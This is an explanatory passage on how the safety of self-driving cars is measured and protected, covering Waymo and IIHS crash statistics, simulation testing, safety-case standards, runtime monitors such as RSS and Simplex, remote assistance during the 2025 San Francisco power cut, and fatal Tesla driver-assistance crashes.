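Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled unreported crashes differently in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

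Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage. In about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less common, which is very close to Waymo's own figure, though the interval is wider (68% to 89%). Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging the reports was subjective, but it is reassuring that two quite different methods agree.

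They also point out that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

### Three deaths or six

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion. In a law firm's article, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026) counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026 and says nobody has proved what caused them. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes a death in September 2025 that is presumably one of the three. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

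In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's three is about half that, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer roughly 10% to 15% of the time. The comparison is also rough, because the three crashes may include some that Waymo's mileage doesn't cover. Given their record on serious injuries, Waymo's cars may well prevent deaths, but the number of fatal crashes doesn't yet prove it.

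### How good should the human driver be?

Automatic emergency braking explains little of Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes. According to Infobae, some critics say the comparison mainly shows that such braking works, because it compares new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old. But according to Waymo, emergency braking roughly halves crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, and those are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about 13% of the total. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes between vehicles was at intersections, from an expected 404 to 15. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

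Rear-end crashes fell much less, by 48%, and make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Other people seem to cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

The human average also includes people who are driving drunk or looking at a phone. It is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries robotaxis prevent if they replace ordinary driving, but beating it doesn't show that a machine is as careful as a person can be. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls this benchmark "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues note that a lower crash rate than humans' doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver in individual traffic conflicts, but it can't calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody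 knows how many miles they drive.

Koopman's objection, as Infobae reports it, is that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases.

### What the average leaves out

Strictly speaking, a mile without a crash is evidence only about the software release that drove it. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because each one alone has too few. Suppose the next release drives 50 million miles, about what the fleet covered in the second quarter of 2026. Even if nobody dies, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, several times the human rate.

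Evidence on injuries builds up again much faster. Over 50 million miles, human drivers would have about 189 injury crashes and Waymo, at its past rate, about 34. If a bad update doubled Waymo's rate, the extra 34 crashes would be easy to notice. Discarding all the old miles after every update would also be too strict, since most updates presumably leave most of the driving unchanged. But some faults cause no crashes at first. Waymo's school-bus fault led to no known collisions, so it would not have shown up in these figures.

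The comparison excludes freeways on both sides because Waymo has driven too little on them, so the 82% figure gives no direct evidence of how safely its cars drive there.

*New cities* have the same problem on a smaller scale. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its rate is 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate there of 0.22. The Atlanta record on its own is therefore too short to show that Waymo is better at avoiding serious injuries. In Los Angeles, where Waymo drove 67 million miles and also had none, the limit is 0.045 against a human rate of 0.15, so the difference is clear. None of the five areas gets appreciable snow, so good results there don't show how the cars would drive in a snowy city.

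The calculations also assume that crashes are independent. That is reasonable for human drivers, who don't all make the same new mistake at once. But vehicles that share software could all fail in the same way after a faulty update or in an unusual storm, and years of good results wouldn't rule this out.

### A strange failure every week

The crash rate already includes injuries from both bizarre and ordinary failures, so we can't conclude from a bizarre failure that the cars are more dangerous than people either. A car that drives into a flood may make a mistake that almost anyone would avoid, but it may also avoid hundreds of junction crashes that people would have had.

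Suppose that once a week, one of Waymo's cars did something bizarre and injured someone, on top of the crashes already recorded. The fleet drives nearly 4 million miles a week, so this would add about 0.26 injury crashes per million miles. The total would rise from 0.67 to 0.93, still 75% below the human rate of 3.77.

A single strange failure, such as one on a flooded road, is enough to show that the software has a fault, though not how often the fault matters. Engineers should fix the fault however good the average safety record is, especially if it could cause a much worse crash next time.

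### Simulating only the dangerous moments

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone and need other methods. One is to simulate dangerous moments far more often than they occur, then adjust the results to account for their true frequency.

As a made-up example, suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once every 100,000 miles. Engineers simulate 10,000 versions of this, and the car hits the child in 20. The estimated rate is

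(20 / 10,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 in 50 million miles

On real roads, it would take about a billion miles to see 20 such crashes. A simulator can make them more frequent, and testers can correct for this when they estimate the real crash rate. If an event x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulator, each simulated crash counts as p(x)/q(x) of a real one. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng, Liu and colleagues trained simulated road users to act dangerously at the moments when it mattered most, which made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

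This faster method depends on several assumptions. If children actually run out ten times as often as assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The simulated children must also move like real ones and be as hard to see. If nobody thought to include an event, q(x) is zero, so the event adds nothing to the estimate, however common or deadly it is. The estimated risk will then be too low, with no sign in the results that anything is missing.

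Simulated traffic may produce surprising combinations of familiar behaviour, but not a kind of object or behaviour that the simulator cannot represent.

### Near misses and minor crashes

Minor collisions and near misses are much more common than serious crashes, so engineers can measure their rate sooner. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles with trained operators as enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor events. That distance would provide almost no information about the rate of deaths.

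Estimating deaths from near misses requires an assumption about how many near misses occur for each death, and this ratio can differ between people and machines. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all police-reportable crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries, so the figure for all crashes understated the improvement in injury crashes. For another system, it could overstate the improvement. A car that brakes smoothly for everything it detects may have very few near misses and still hit a pedestrian at full speed because it failed to detect them.

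Near misses have an advantage over simulation because they can reveal a situation nobody thought of, as long as somebody notices when it happens. However, a car that fails to detect a hazard may also fail to record that it nearly hit it.

### Lists of scenarios

A *scenario catalogue* is a list of situations the car must handle, such as a cyclist turning across its path or a lorry cutting in. Engineers run many versions of each, in a simulator or on a test track. By the rule of three, if the car passes 300 versions without a failure, its failure rate in that scenario is probably below 1%, provided the versions resemble what happens on the road.

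Catalogues can include real crashes. Waymo re-created fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't show how often the software would cause a crash that no person would have caused.

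A perfect score also gives no evidence of how the car will handle situations missing from the list. Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to work out roughly how often to expect a new kind of situation, but not what it will be or whether the car can handle it.

### Arguing that a car is safe

Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release by testing it against set criteria and by relying on a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. It doesn't use its crash statistics for this decision. The main claim in a safety case might be "this car is acceptably safe without a driver in Phoenix". Narrower claims about, say, detecting pedestrians at night support it, and test results, simulations and road data support those.

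ISO 21448, from 2022, is one of two standards that guide much of this work. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, for instance because a camera can't see through fog or a model has never learned to recognise a wheelchair. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make the known hazards acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough, though following the standard can't prove that they have found every hazard.

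UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped to write, lists many topics that a safety case must address, including hazards that developers tend to forget. It requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. A car's compliance is therefore only as convincing as its makers' evidence, and people who want to release a product may be too easily convinced by their own argument. Outsiders can recheck Waymo's crash rates from the data it publishes, but they can't recheck its safety case from the public description.

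The most useful part of UL 4600 for unforeseen situations is its requirement that developers keep checking their safety argument after release. They must choose measurements that would reveal a false claim and track them on the road. If they claim that the car stays stopped for school buses, a single violation counts against that claim, even if nobody is hurt and the crash rate is excellent. General measurements, such as how often the car brakes hard or needs remote help, may also reveal a problem that nobody listed, but only after the car has encountered it.

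## What limits the harm when the model is wrong?

Companies limit the harm by keeping cars out of conditions they handle badly, adding sensors, checking the model's plans, stopping the car and asking people for help. These measures all help in some situations, but most work only if a person or system detects the model's error, which is often the hardest part.

### Keeping cars out of the flood

An operating restriction is the simplest safeguard, but it works only if the company or the car can detect when conditions are outside the limits. A car can easily check its speed and its position on a map, but weather is harder to check.

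Waymo tracked a storm heading for the San Francisco Bay Area, reduced its fleet, and paused the service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

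A forecast covers a whole city, but a car needs to detect the depth of water at one junction. If the forecast can't provide that depth, the car has to estimate it using its own perception, so the restriction depends on the system it is meant to protect. Waymo could suspend service whenever forecasters expect heavy rain, but it would then lose service on many days when no street floods.

Some companies don't enforce the limits they set. In a Scientific American opinion article from around the start of 2024, *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the engineer Steven Shladover points out that Tesla designed Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, for limited-access freeways but let drivers switch it on anywhere.

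### Two sensors that fail together

Suppose a car's cameras miss a stopped lorry in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and its radar in 1 of every 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same lorry in only 1 of every 100,000.

Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 something disables both sensors, such as wet snow caked over the front of the car. Both sensors then miss about 11 lorries in 100,000 instead of one. Improving either sensor would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for most of the misses.

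How the software combines the sensors also matters. If the car brakes when either one detects an obstacle, it misses few obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both. Braking only when both detect one leaves few false alarms, but the car then misses about 1% of the lorries, ten times as many as with cameras alone.

Waymo uses lidar for precise shapes, cameras for signs and colours, and radar for speed and for seeing through heavy rain, fog or dust. These sensors rely on different physics, so one kind of weather is unlikely to disable all of them. However, a single network that combines their readings can still misinterpret them because of flaws it learned in training. In the Fail2Drive tests, TransFuser++ drove into a wall with a road printed on it even though its lidar was working.

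### A rule for keeping your distance

Engineers can also check a learned planner against rules that people have written. A well-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its basic rule is that a car must be able to stop in time even if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The minimum distance is

v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

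Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's response time. The car might accelerate at up to a during that time, but it then brakes at a rate of at least b. The vehicle ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms are the distance the car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is how far the other vehicle travels before it stops. If the gap is smaller than this minimum, the car has to brake.

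If both vehicles are travelling at 65 mph, t is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 6 and 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 37 m. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the minimum is about 90 m.

The rule is reliable only when the perception software supplies accurate numbers. If the software wrongly tracks a stationary lorry as moving at 65 mph, the rule allows a gap of 37 m when the car needs 90 m. If the software doesn't detect the lorry, the rule never applies to it. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes adding some distance to cover small sensor errors. This is enough for an error of a metre or two, but not for a lorry the software hasn't detected.

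According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS aims to guarantee only that a car won't cause an accident, not that it won't be in one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the proof leaves out some events, such as another driver's reckless cut-in or a comet. A mattress that falls off a lorry is probably excluded too, because it can stop much more abruptly than any vehicle could brake.

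### Handing over to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* adds a second controller to the learned one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller whose behavior nobody can guarantee, a simple controller that typically just stops the vehicle safely, and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the vehicle.

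*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives an example in which the simple controller brakes as hard as possible. It can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the braking distance, v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a, is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor therefore checks whether the learned controller's next action would leave too little room to stop. At 25 mph, braking at 7 m/s² takes 8.9 m, and a car that makes ten decisions a second travels 1.1 m between decisions. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller by the time the obstacle is 10 m away.

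This design lets engineers prove the braking controller safe without understanding the learned one. But *Certified Control* (2021) objects that perception is more complicated and error-prone than control in a self-driving car, and in the standard design the monitor relies on the same perception system as the learned controller. If that system misses an obstacle, the monitor won't trigger the switch to the braking controller.

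*Certified Control* suggests giving the monitor its own simplified perception system. If that system only checked for solid objects in the car's path, for example, it would not have had to classify the woman in Tempe as a vehicle or a bicycle.

A monitor can tolerate some missed detections if they are brief. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another vehicle could often avoid a collision despite frequent misses. The length of each gap in detection mattered much more than how often misses occurred. This makes unfamiliar objects dangerous, because a network is likely to miss them in many frames in a row.

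Distance rules also fail to flag plans that are safe now but lead to a bad situation later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) put faulty high-level commands into a highway simulator and found that conventional safety monitors didn't detect them. Similarly, a Waymo car that drives between the cones into an empty closed lane may not break any distance rule.

### Fewer collisions, but also fewer successful routes

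*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of such checks. It tests SparseDriveV2, a learned planner that uses only cameras, with safeguards added one at a time and no retraining. The table gives the results on Fail2Drive, averaged over familiar and changed routes.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| + rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
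| + better perception for the checks | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| + recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with perfect knowledge of the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The rule checks reject plans that would probably cause a collision or leave the road. They prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the success rate fell slightly because the checks don't supply a better plan. When they reject one, the car brakes and may stay stuck.

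Better perception improved both figures, though some of the gain probably came from adding lidar to a planner that had none. When a language model chose a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around an obstacle, the car completed more routes but had almost three times as many collisions as when it simply braked.

The language model took four to five seconds per request, and the simulator paused until the model responded. A real car at 25 mph would travel about 50 m in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results don't show protection during such a delay.

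Simpler monitors did worse on a subset of the routes. Adding RSS lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, and a monitor that slowed the car when the planner's uncertainty was high lowered it to 46.3%. In one scene, the uncertainty warning didn't last the three consecutive updates the monitor required, and the car hit a pedestrian. The comparison is a little unfair to RSS because in this test it could replace a plan only with a higher-scoring one, so the system sometimes rejected the braking that RSS called for.

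Monitors can also detect a problem too late. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested two kinds of alarm in 2,000 simulated navigation scenarios, of which 316 ended in a collision. In 78 of those collisions, neither alarm gave enough warning. An alarm did go off in all 78, but typically 0.05 seconds too late to be useful.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect a coming collision one second before impact. The monitor computes its score in three or four milliseconds, and it was very accurate when vehicles were merging. But with only one second's warning, a car travelling at 65 mph that began braking half a second later would still hit a stationary obstacle at about 57 mph. Half of the test episodes were crashes, so the results don't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in ordinary driving.

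### A stop that can kill

Almost all these safeguards end in braking, so it matters where the car stops. On a city street, other drivers are moving slowly and expect vehicles to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 26 m to stop from 25 mph, but 104 m from 65 mph. Drivers on a freeway also have to realise that the car ahead is stationary and not just slow.

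*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) summarises two crashes in October 2025 that each killed the driver of a Tesla standing still in a live freeway lane. On 6 October, a lorry clipped a Model 3 in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, a pickup truck hit another Model 3 from behind in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m.

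The link to driver assistance became public only in August 2026, when the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's filings with the US regulator. For both crashes, Tesla reported the car's speed as 0 mph and confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged. It blacked out its account of what happened, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's operating area.

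Nobody outside Tesla can therefore say why the cars stopped, or whether the drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* names needless braking as the obvious possible cause of the Florida crash, but acknowledges that the driver may have had a medical emergency. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* says the system may have stopped the car because the driver was ill or asleep. If so, the fallback may have worked as intended and still left the car in a deadly place.

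The hard shoulder is usually a much better place to stop, but the car may have to change lanes at speed to reach it, using the same perception that has just failed. Pulling over can also cause harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, because its software had not detected that she was underneath.

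### 1,600 stoppages in a power cut

A stop that is safe for one car can cause harm when hundreds of cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

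Fortune (2025) reported that some cars waited in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had only a little over 2,500 cars across all five of its areas at the time, so some cars probably stopped more than once.

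People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars by hand. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation itself. Emergency workers once waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching a Waymo representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's standard needs a minimum requirement for a safe fallback. He says a car should arguably count as Level 3, which requires a person ready to take over, rather than Level 4 if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

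### Help from someone who isn't there

Remote assistants could in principle deal with almost any strange situation, because people can use common sense. Koopman thinks robotaxis can't yet operate widely without them, and says the safety of remote assistance depends on four conditions.

*The car has to detect when it needs human help.* Koopman says this problem is far from solved, because models tend to be overconfident on edge cases. A car that plans to drive into a blocked road at full speed won't request help.

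*The person has to understand the situation.* Live video may not show whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was hit, or that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

*The person needs enough time and authority to act.* Koopman estimates that a person can need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene. In 20 seconds, a car travels 224 m at 25 mph and 580 m at 65 mph, so remote help is mostly useful once the car has stopped. Company policy may also forbid a remote assistant to move the car.

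*The remote agent has to be right.* If a car can't tell whether a light is red and the agent says it is green, the car has no way to correct the mistake. In January, a Waymo drove past a school bus after a remote agent answered its question wrongly.

The power cut shows that there must also be enough assistants. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive each minute, 600 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next car to request help waits 15 minutes. A company that hires enough people for an ordinary day can therefore fail badly when a single event makes cars across the whole fleet request help at once. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.

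Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but the cars will also rely more on the model at each junction. The change wouldn't help if the cars lost their wireless connection, a possibility Smith raises. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

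### A driver with almost nothing to do

In a Level 2 car, the driver is the fallback. They are already at the scene and have full control, but they may not be paying attention.

In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when prompted in a non-emergency. They were slower on average if they had been reading. A car at 65 mph travels 58 m in 2 seconds and more than 750 m in 26. People react faster in an emergency, but these drivers were prompted. If a model is wrong and its output shows no uncertainty, the driver has to notice the problem without a prompt.

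Better automation can make it harder for drivers to stay attentive. Suppose someone drives 12,000 miles a year in a car that needs correcting once every 10,000 miles. They have to watch the road all year to be ready for about one correction. In a four-week trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2020, drivers with a lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning.

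NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* lists 467 crashes involving Autopilot, in which 14 people died. The agency was concerned that the system's controls might not keep drivers engaged enough to prevent crashes. It judged that in 211 of the crashes, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Because these are counts rather than rates, they don't show whether the same people would have crashed less often without Autopilot.

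Drivers can become complacent quickly. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida at about 68 mph, killing its driver, and neither the system nor the driver tried to avoid the collision. Tesla said the driver had taken his hands off the wheel immediately after switching Autopilot on, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Autopilot was Engaged During Fatal Florida Crash* (2019).

Shladover recommends tracking the driver's gaze with infrared cameras, which Ford and General Motors already used when he wrote. The cameras can detect a driver who is looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

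### Do better drivers need fewer rules?

Shladover also argues that driving software can't depend entirely on machine learning and needs "explicit algorithmic safety guardrails". He points out that US drivers have a fatal crash only about once in 3.6 million hours, a level of reliability that complex software rarely reaches. A rule about stopping distance still holds on a road that wasn't in the model's training data, as long as the perception system provides correct measurements.

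Opponents of hand-written rules argue that they are crude and that a good model drives better without them. Guan and colleagues warn in their survey of end-to-end driving that filtering a planner's output can make a car behave abruptly or get stuck, and can hide weaknesses that engineers should fix.

Suppose a safety layer rejects 90% of dangerous plans and 0.1% of good ones. If one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of a million plans the layer rejects 900 dangerous ones and 999 good ones. If the planner improves until only one plan in 100,000 is dangerous, the layer rejects 9 dangerous plans and about 1,000 good ones. The layer is then worth having only if a dangerous plan does more than about 110 times as much harm as a needless intervention. That may well be true of a rule against hitting a pedestrian, but not of every rule, so engineers should adjust the layer as the planner improves.

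Waymo prefers a few large models that learn from data over what it calls "brittle human priors", but it describes its independent check on every planned path as "non-negotiable". The check enforces physical limits and traffic laws, though it is also partly a learned system.

The *AutoAgent0* results partly support the sceptics. Its safeguards raised the success rate by 37 percentage points for UniAD, the weakest of three planners, by 20 for SparseDriveV2 and by only 5 for BridgeDrive, the strongest. But a planner that rarely fails has less room to improve. The safeguards removed about 55% of failures for each of the two weaker planners and 35% for BridgeDrive. BridgeDrive also had less to gain from the extra perception, because it already used lidar and the safeguards relied on a version of BridgeDrive's own detector.

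The safeguards raised BridgeDrive's success rate from 75.0% to 85.3% on the changed routes, but only from 95.0% to 95.3% on familiar ones.
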